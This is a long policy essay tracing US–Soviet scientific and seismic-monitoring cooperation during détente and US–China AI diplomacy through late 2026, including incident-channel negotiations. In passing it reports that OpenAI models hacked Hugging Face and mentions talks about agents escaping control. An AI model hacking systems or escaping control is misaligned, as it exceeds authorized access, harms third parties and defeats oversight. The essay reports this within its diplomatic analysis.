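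Critics of the exchanges thought the United States had little to lose by cutting them. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* argued that the Soviet Union had sent mainly scientists to visit American research centers, to learn about technology with military uses. If so, cutting the exchanges was good policy whether or not the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. But the agencies' reports describe a more even trade. Intelligence reviewers worried about sensitive instruments, but they also found that some projects gave the United States useful information. One-sided exchanges would also have given the United States more leverage, since Moscow would have had more to lose.

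Critics of linkage objected that it left science exposed to political disputes. The Scientist's *Science, Technology and Superpowers* argued that programs announced at summits, with science as "an instrument of convenience", were vulnerable to the next political crisis. Of the eleven working groups under the 1972 science and technology agreement, a few had produced respectable results, several had struggled, and some that started late were only getting under way when the agreement ended. Stopping and restarting was especially harmful to this work because partners could need years to become productive, as the environmental groups had found.

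The hostage argument is right about the damage, but it omits how the projects began. The National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) describes the eleven agreements as a centerpiece of Kissinger's effort to improve relations. Without that political purpose, many of the projects would probably have had no official approval or access. Scientists had benefited from good relations in 1972, so they could hardly expect their work to be unaffected when relations were bad in 1980. The Sakharov boycott showed that some scientists did not want to keep their work separate from politics.

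At least one arrangement outlived the summit agreement it belonged to. In 1983 and early 1984, the State Department was preparing to renew an arrangement between the US National Bureau of Standards and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, although the broader science and technology agreement had expired. Officials called the arrangement a "private" agreement, and it consisted of open-ended individual exchanges. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the US government postponed its planning meeting and those of seven other groups, but two Americans still made visits under the arrangement in the first half of 1980.

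## Revival, seismic monitoring and the later fate of both kinds of agreement, 1985–2026

When cooperation revived after 1984, political decisions came before most of the new technical work. In June 1984, while Soviet negotiators were still staying away from the nuclear arms talks, Reagan offered to restart the joint committees on the environment, health, housing and agriculture. The arms talks reopened in Geneva in March 1985, the month Gorbachev became Soviet leader. According to The Arctic Institute's *Environmental Détente* (2021), Reagan and Gorbachev called for a joint report on climate change after meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, and the report came out in 1990. The new space agreement came in April 1987.

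The same essay quotes a scholar, Kristian Åtland, who thought that cooperation between Soviet and Western Arctic scientists "spilled over into the political and military spheres". This is doubtful as an explanation of the thaw, because the leaders had started meeting before most of the new Arctic work began. But in 1986 American scientists installed seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, hoping to show that a test ban could work. If technical cooperation ever helped arms control directly, it was probably through this project.

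### The earthquake working group

Earthquake prediction was an odd subject for an agreement about pollution. Amramina traces its inclusion to Gordon MacDonald, the White House official who negotiated the draft in May 1972. MacDonald was a geophysicist, and the American seismologist Frank Press had told him about promising Soviet research. Most of the American agencies concerned did not notice the addition until the agreement was ready to sign.

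Soviet scientists believed they had found a warning sign of large earthquakes in the ratio between the speeds of two kinds of wave that earthquakes send out, fast pressure waves and slower shear waves. In their records, the ratio changed before a large earthquake, then returned to normal just before it struck. The change began three months before the severe Tashkent earthquake of 1966, but only a month before smaller ones.

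To test the idea, American researchers went to Garm, a remote observatory in Tajikistan with twenty years of continuous records. Small earthquakes happened there every day. One of the researchers, Peter Molnar, spent at least three months a year there from 1973 to 1977.

The method did not lead to reliable earthquake prediction, and after thirty more years of research seismologists had little hope of finding one that would. The group still produced useful work. Shamita Das, from an American observatory, and the Soviet theorist Boris Kostrov wrote 14 papers and a book on how earthquakes start and spread. Two Soviet stations also joined the Pacific tsunami warning system.

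Some of the research sites were so close to nuclear test sites that people wondered whether the research was really about earthquakes. Kissinger denied knowing of any use of the research for detecting nuclear tests. According to Amramina, the scientists were mostly interested in earthquakes, but the same instruments and skills could detect explosions.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

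Seismologists first work out where the waves came from. Many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill, or in places where nobody could be testing a bomb.

Seismologists then compare the pressure waves with the shear waves. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so it produces strong pressure waves and relatively weak shear waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces much stronger shear waves.

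Recording at high frequencies also helps detect small tests. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reproduces two recordings that a Norwegian station made on 14 September 1979. The instruments showed a distant earthquake at low frequencies and, at higher frequencies, a sharp spike from a nuclear test of only half a kiloton in Kazakhstan. High-frequency waves fade with distance, which is one reason to want stations close to a test site.

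Measuring the size of an explosion is harder, and it mattered because of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the basic formula:

M = A + B log q + correction

Here M is the strength of the recorded waves and q is the size of the explosion in kilotons. A and B come from earlier explosions of known size, and the correction allows for differences in rock. The American formula relied mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves, so a test of the same size in Kazakhstan would look larger. American scientists knew about the problem by 1965, when they applied the formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska and got 300 kilotons.

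In 1977 a US Air Force panel accepted that measurements of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. As a result, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations from 1981 to 1990. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the measurements were consistent with Soviet compliance.

Officials also described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But seismologists could reduce the uncertainty by combining different kinds of waves. When each method has an uncertainty factor K and the errors are independent, combining Z methods gives a factor of K^(1/√Z). If K is two, a second method reduces the factor to 1.6 and a third to 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union would make more kinds of waves usable.

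### The stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, and Reagan declined to do the same. Two months later, at a conference in Copenhagen, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed that scientists use private money to set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev.

Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been developing a similar idea. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed joint stations around the test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov spent a weekend seeking government approval and then signed an agreement with NRDC's chairman. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

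NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the group's first-year costs at $2.4 million. Its scientists had surface instruments running at three sites by late summer and planned to put more sensitive ones in 300-foot boreholes, where they could detect explosions of a few tons on the test site.

Only the American half of the project was private, although Velikhov called the project a private effort, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The Communist Party's Central Committee endorsed the agreement and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team, in a resolution dated the day the Americans arrived, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (CPSU CC, 1986). The committee also told the party's propaganda department to publicize the work on television and in *Pravda*.

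The US government was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring system Washington preferred. The seismologists did not get to Nevada until 1988.

At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Gorbachev's moratorium lasted until February 1987. The teams used chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. The project's most important early result was probably political, since it showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners install instruments near a secret site.

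But Soviet officials had accepted something similar before. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the United States proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets agreed a few months later. Van der Vink and Paine report that Washington then withdrew the offer because it had restricted technology exports over Afghanistan.

### What the environmental agreement contributed

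Amramina argues that the environmental agreement of 1972 laid the foundation for the monitoring project. The evidence suggests a more limited contribution.

| Part of the project | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The idea | Velikhov and Cochran separately; the American seismologist Charles Archambeau had also designed a monitoring system |
| Formal basis | A new agreement between NRDC and the Soviet academy |
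| American funding | NRDC |
| Soviet seismologists | The Institute of Physics of the Earth, which also ran Garm |
| American seismologists | Both veterans of the earthquake group and newcomers |
| Soviet permission | The Communist Party leadership |

David Simpson, who had led American work at Garm, was among the veterans. Amramina says that these veterans knew how the Soviet academic system worked and had realistic expectations, and that their Soviet colleagues were more at ease with Americans. But Archambeau had no other connection with the earthquake group, and von Hippel and colleagues do not mention the environmental agreement in their account. They emphasize the conferences and workshops they helped organize, while Amramina emphasizes the working groups.

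The older contacts probably made the project faster and easier. They can't explain why it started in 1986, because by then the seismologists had been working together for more than a decade.

### Effects on test-ban policy

The clearest effect was in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted on 8 August 1986 to stop funding nuclear tests above one kiloton for a year, as long as the Soviet Union also held back. Christopher Paine, the congressional staff member who devised the measure, had attended the Moscow workshop. He recalls in *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote surprised even supporters of a test ban. NRDC reported that some moderate members saw the monitoring project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing.

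House negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate a few days before the Reykjavik summit, and it did not become law. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea even as it complained that seismologists had no hard data from there.

The Reagan administration wanted to use a system called CORRTEX instead. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. Because the cable has to be in place beforehand, CORRTEX can't detect secret tests and would be useless for enforcing a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues considered this an advantage.

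That year the two governments tried CORRTEX on an American test. CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140. The excess was within CORRTEX's normal margin of error, so it did not show that the United States had cheated, but the result made American complaints about seismic methods look weaker.

van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle to a test ban was American unwillingness to stop testing. Paine worked for NRDC by the time he co-wrote the article, so he was hardly neutral, but the former Pentagon official's account supports him. If they are right, better monitoring could remove an excuse without changing the policy behind it.

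Governments eventually built on the stations. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities, the US Geological Survey and the Soviet academy began a joint program, with about 20 stations planned in the Soviet Union. The US National Science Foundation (NSF 1996) described the university network in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan as a useful supplement to official test-ban monitoring.

The Senate approved the 1974 threshold treaty in September 1990, after negotiators added new verification rules. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American tests and required negotiations on a complete ban. Those talks produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but von Hippel and colleagues note that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has observed it since 1998.

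The monitoring project was only one of several causes. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia and France had stopped testing. Protests in Kazakhstan, after two tests leaked radiation in 1989, had helped close the Soviet test site there. But the stations showed that monitoring inside the Soviet Union was possible, and some members of Congress acted on that. No other technical project under the summit agreements had as much effect, though the 1972 agreement deserves only part of the credit.

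### Expert networks and Gorbachev

Some political scientists think scientists influence arms control by developing shared ideas across borders. Emanuel Adler argued in the early 1990s that a group of American experts worked out the theory of arms control, brought it into their government, and helped persuade Soviet leaders of it. On this view, the ABM Treaty partly reflected an idea that experts on both sides had come to share. Evangelista (1999) made a similar argument about networks of scientists and activists in the later Cold War.

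*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists three strategies these networks used: making joint policy proposals, appealing to the other country's public or legislature, and acting directly. The seismic project combined all three. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) distinguish direct influence on a government from indirect influence through others. Velikhov had direct access to Gorbachev, while in Washington the scientists had to work mostly through Congress and the press.

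Shared expertise does not guarantee agreement. *Science and politics in early nuclear test ban negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a technical conference in the late 1950s at which Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data.

The main objection is that Gorbachev's choices mattered more. He stopped testing nine months before NRDC signed its agreement, so the project could not have caused the moratorium. His government also had to approve the stations. Soviet scientists had known Americans through official exchanges since the 1950s, but under earlier leaders those contacts produced nothing comparable.

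A supporter of the expert-network argument could answer that Velikhov had known Gorbachev since December 1984, before the moratorium, and that Soviet scientists had advised against copying Reagan's planned missile defense in space. Gorbachev may therefore have got some of his ideas from scientists. This seems right, but on this account Gorbachev's role was still decisive, since he chose which scientists to listen to. Weapons experts also deserve more credit on this account than the people who worked together on pollution or heart disease.

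### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, threatened the ABM Treaty's ban on space-based defenses. In 1985 his administration adopted a broader reading of the treaty that would have allowed more testing. It also accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, because the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory.

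In 1987 Velikhov arranged for three members of Congress, NRDC staff and two journalists to visit the unfinished radar. The visitors saw that it had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions and that its wavelength was too long to direct interceptors. They concluded that it was for early warning.

The scientists' visit provided useful evidence about the radar's purpose and made the violation look less threatening, but the American government was right that the radar's location broke the treaty. Two years later Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to demolish the radar.

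### After the Soviet Union

Technical cooperation became more practical in the 1990s. At an arms workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an American physicist, suggested that the Soviet Union turn uranium from surplus warheads into fuel for power plants. The resulting deal converted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads. From 1993 to 2013 it provided about half the fuel for American reactors, and sales brought in roughly $17 billion. Technical contacts helped to carry out disarmament in this case, although the money gave both sides a strong reason to continue.

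The United States and Russia replaced the 1972 environmental agreement with a new one in June 1994. Most of the old working groups had stopped by the mid-1990s, but Amramina found that the one on nature protection was still active in 2021, under the US Fish and Wildlife Service and the Russian environment ministry.

### The end of the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or hostile smaller states. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. In May 2002 the two presidents signed a brief treaty reducing deployed nuclear warheads, and the ABM Treaty ended in June.

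The treaty had survived very bad relations and shrinking exchanges in the early 1980s, but it ended in 2002, when relations were fairly good and Americans and Russians were living together on the International Space Station. It ended because the American government no longer wanted the limits, and cooperation in other fields gave the government no reason to keep them.

### Technical ties after the invasion of Ukraine

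Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to further cuts in scientific cooperation. In March the other seven members of the Arctic Council paused their work with Russia, and in June the White House told federal agencies to wind down research partnerships with Russian state institutions. The cuts harmed Arctic research, although Anisimov, Nyland and Sergunin present the 1972 environmental agreement as a model for carrying out a 2017 agreement on Arctic science.

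The space station was the most important exception. In July 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to keep carrying each other's crews, and joint flights continued. Neither side could easily run the station alone, because the Russian section helped keep it in orbit and the American section supplied much of its power.

Seismic monitoring also continued through the international network for the test-ban treaty. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, it said it would keep its stations running. The space station and the monitoring network both gave Russia and the United States something they still wanted, which most research partnerships apparently did not.

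### The expiry of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit on long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades.

Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides negotiated. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to avoid drastic steps for six months, but such a deal would have been much weaker than a treaty. By August there was still no dialogue, according to Kommersant's *Как американское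 «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text of their joint declaration, in which they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration's other points were about reforming the United Nations, producing more refined petroleum and limiting the International Criminal Court.

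The nuclear paragraph contains no limits, dates or inspection arrangements. In the Arms Control Association article, Daryl Kimball calls it useful but "woefully insufficient". He points out that the three countries have been discussing nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results. As of December 2026, no negotiations on a replacement for New START had begun.

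## US–China talks on AI and what they have been paired with, 2023–2026

On the day of the three-way talks in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping met separately and discussed AI. By then, their governments had been holding official talks on AI, with long gaps, for two and a half years. Foreign policy officials ran the first talks, in 2024, but trade negotiators had taken over by 2026.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

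President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They also restored contacts between their armed forces and agreed to work together against fentanyl, an opioid that traffickers make largely from Chinese chemicals. Their climate envoys had released a joint statement the day before.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

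The two countries discussed nuclear arms control in separate talks, which opened in Washington shortly before the Woodside summit. China suspended them in July 2024 because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. This was linkage used as a threat, and it stopped the nuclear talks but not the AI talks.

Four months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was narrow and had no means of verification, since neither country could see how the other's command system used AI. But it addressed AI and nuclear weapons together, which no later US–China text seems to have done.

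### AI moves into the trade talks, 2025–2026

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a trade dispute. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths, and end retaliation against American chip companies. The deal did not include AI, but in China's account of the meeting, Xi named AI and infectious diseases among several subjects on which the two countries could cooperate.

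Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts and found that "Washington came away advertising deals" while Beijing advertised a doctrine. Both governments described a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability" but meant different things by the phrase. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into a more practical framework for dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure how much the newly announced channels would achieve.

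Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning official AI talks, according to Asia Times (2026). Asia Times expected the risks of advanced models and intellectual property protection to lead the agenda in September. Chinese commentators said the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing their lead. OpenAI's models had also hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, which gave the governments a more immediate reason to discuss accidents.

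The talks took place in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). This was the two countries' first dialogue on AI in Trump's second term. China's commerce ministry called it their first ever, although the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier.

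Trump publicly showed much less interest in new rules. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, the day of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### The September agreement in two versions

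The two governments announced the results separately on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI paragraph from each announcement. For the other subjects, the American version in the table comes from Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Associated Press's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese version comes from a list by China's state news agency, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

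| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
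| Warnings | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| Coal | China will import at least 10 million metric tons in 2027 and 2028 | Not in the list |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House therefore does not seem to have meant "SI incident" to describe a rarer and more serious event than "AI incident", though it could sound that way because researchers normally use "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

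The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list does not mention this agreement, and Chinese officials continued to say "AI". The two governments' published accounts therefore differ on at least one supposed agreement, although it is a minor one.

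The other differences in the AI paragraphs are smaller. "By November" would have allowed an October meeting, unlike "in November". Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so both seem to have counted the New York meeting as the first.

The texts do not specify important details. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Several weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

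Chinese commentary suggests that negotiators knew about these gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What the US–China AI dialogue in November will discuss"), by the commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, someone involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article suggested starting with common definitions of a "major risk" and of serious loss of control, then setting rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should follow if a government failed to report one.

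China did not present the bilateral talks as a replacement for wider ones. On 28 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China had moved toward the narrower American approach of safety talks and warnings. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. In July China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

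### What officials added in speech

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither government's AI paragraph includes this commitment.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026, also on ChinaTechNews). Exchanging test methods would be technical cooperation that goes well beyond a warning line, but the two sides agreed in writing only to "exchange views".

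### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Loosening such controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on basic safety measures for AI. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control". It presents this as Xi's position, but describes a planned "action plan" for the relationship as agreed by both sides.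 It does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel.

In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. A little later he described a narrower rule, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions.

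The difference matters because a rule covering every military decision would affect drones that choose their own targets, while a rule about launching major operations might allow them as long as a person had ordered the operation. The word "involved" is also unclear, since an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets an hour is involved in some sense.

Xinhua's account contains nothing about military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar nine days after the summit, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Xi's general remark about human control makes Bessent's claim believable, but so far the claim is one official's description of a private conversation. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower but much better documented, because both governments wrote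 it down.

### Whether the November round took place

As of early December 2026, no public report seems to confirm that the promised round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026; roughly, "China and the US will resume AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen to discuss risk control and emergency mechanisms"). On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption with Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

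Officials may have met separately in Shenzhen without announcing it, but neither government seems to have publicized any results. Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting itself would "advance" the dialogue. If no separate round took place, the reason is unclear. The new chip controls are an obvious possible reason, but there is no evidence that China withdrew over them.

As late as 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has announced that the channel is operating or reported a test, so it is best treated as an agreement to build one.

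### What else was on the table

The table lists the main subjects at each meeting. The May figures come from New Kerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026) and the September tariff figure from Open Magazine's *US, China Agree on Tariff Recommendations for $60 Billion in Goods* (2026).

| Meeting | AI | Other main subjects | Known conditions between subjects |
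|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreement to hold talks | Military contacts, fentanyl, climate | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Military contacts, fentanyl, technology controls | None |
| Busan, October 2025 | Xi named it as a possible subject for cooperation | Tariffs, farm goods, rare earths, chip companies, fentanyl | Lower US tariffs in return for action on fentanyl ingredients |
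| Beijing, May 2026 | Discussed | 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm goods, Iran, Taiwan | None involving AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way, coal, farm goods, chip controls, narcotics, Iran, military crisis communication | None involving AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken understandings | Tariffs, farm goods, chip controls, narcotics, Taiwan, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz | None involving AI |

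The United States explicitly linked the extra tariff it had imposed over fentanyl to Chinese action, halving the rate in exchange for promises to control the drug's ingredients. Nothing comparable connects AI to any other subject. China's September list just places the AI dialogue between cooperation against narcotics and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. There may be private conditions, which governments often prefer not to publish.

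The United States and China have not paired pandemics with AI. Xi mentioned the two together in Busan, but the only health agreement in the written results of the 2026 summits concerns narcotics. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that countries could start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The agreement that Trump and Xi announced days later did not include such a ban.

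Climate has not been paired with AI either, except that the two governments discussed both at Woodside in 2023. Even then they dealt with them in separate documents, and China's list of September 2026 does not include climate.

Nuclear risk is a partial exception because of the Lima statement. At the September 2026 summit where they set up the AI dialogue, Trump and Xi discussed Iran's nuclear program but made no new commitment about their own arsenals. They discussed nuclear arms with Putin in Shenzhen (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026). AI also came up in Shenzhen that day, but the declaration from the meeting with Putin does not mention it.

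In practice, AI has been paired with trade. Bessent and He handled both in September, whereas environmental officials negotiated the 1972 environmental agreement. This arrangement gives the AI talks regular access to people close to both leaders. It may also leave the talks with less technical expertise, and the same officials handle the dispute over chips. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding on military AI, but he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

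The trade side is unsettled. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip controls and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the tariff truce expires in January 2027.

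## Applying the détente record to AI diplomacy

Several analysts have used Cold War agreements as models for US–China cooperation on AI. Most draw on the arms treaties, the naval agreement or the smallpox campaign. Hardly any discuss what happened to the technical agreements of 1972 after US–Soviet relations broke down, although that experience is the most relevant to bundling AI with other subjects.

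### Arms control as the model

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) argues that the United States and China should negotiate over AI much as Kissinger had once negotiated over missiles. It proposes that Biden and Xi meet privately to compare how they see the risks and what they are doing to keep their own companies from exporting those risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists would advise them before the next round of talks. In the longer run, the paper calls for an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

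They did not expect either country to give up AI. They thought calls for a pause or a world authority would fail as the Baruch Plan had in 1946, when the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal to put all atomic weapons under a UN body.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for "a new détente based on AI arms control". He wants the American and Chinese governments to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which has found serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson concedes that the agreements of the 1970s were fragile and that Soviet leaders would not discuss limits until they had caught up. He thinks China should instead negotiate now, while it is behind, because being behind makes it vulnerable to an American attack.

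This is the weakest step in his argument. Nuclear parity was one reason Moscow agreed to negotiate, and a country that is behind can reasonably fear that limits would keep it behind. The Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected while only the United States had the bomb, is probably the closer precedent. ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* similarly suggests that Beijing may become more willing to hold serious arms talks as its nuclear arsenal approaches parity.

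The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a more basic objection, that Washington can try to deter Beijing but can't decide for it whether there will be peace. That is a good reason to doubt proposals that need China to accept lasting limits, but it matters less for a warning line, which each side could use to protect itself.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

In a 2021 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Military drones would follow agreed rules when they met another country's forces. Governments would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and officers might have a hotline for questions. Outsiders can see whether a drone kept its distance even though they can't see how its software makes decisions.

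Horowitz and Scharre wanted rules that countries would follow out of self-interest. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end.

*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) describes a case that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not cover. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American Predator drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then hit it. The pilot's maneuvers would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

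Horowitz and Scharre raise the main objections themselves. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous incidents continued. Countries also abandon rules that make a valuable weapon useless. In the First World War, navies stopped following the old law on capturing merchant ships because submarines had to surface to obey it, which exposed them to attack. However, Zhou Bo, a Chinese colonel, recommended measures on military AI in 2020 and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

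Few people have worked out the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports a $100,000 grant to study the idea. A participant in the resulting workshop thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the years before. The AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles the proposed hotline, but no public rules define what counts as an incident. Under the naval agreement, officers had such rules before they began raising complaints, so they knew what to complain about.

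### Cooperation without a bargain

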